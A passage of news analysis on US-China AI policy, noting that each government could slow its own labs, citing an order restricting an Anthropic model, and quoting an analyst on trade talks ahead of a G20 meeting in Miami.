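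Each leader could slow his own country's laboratories somewhat without the other's cooperation. The order to Anthropic showed that Washington can restrict a model quickly, and Beijing has at least as much power over Chinese companies. Neither has used that power to delay a training run for fear of losing control of AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group said that progress was far easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that early success on farm trade could build trust. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
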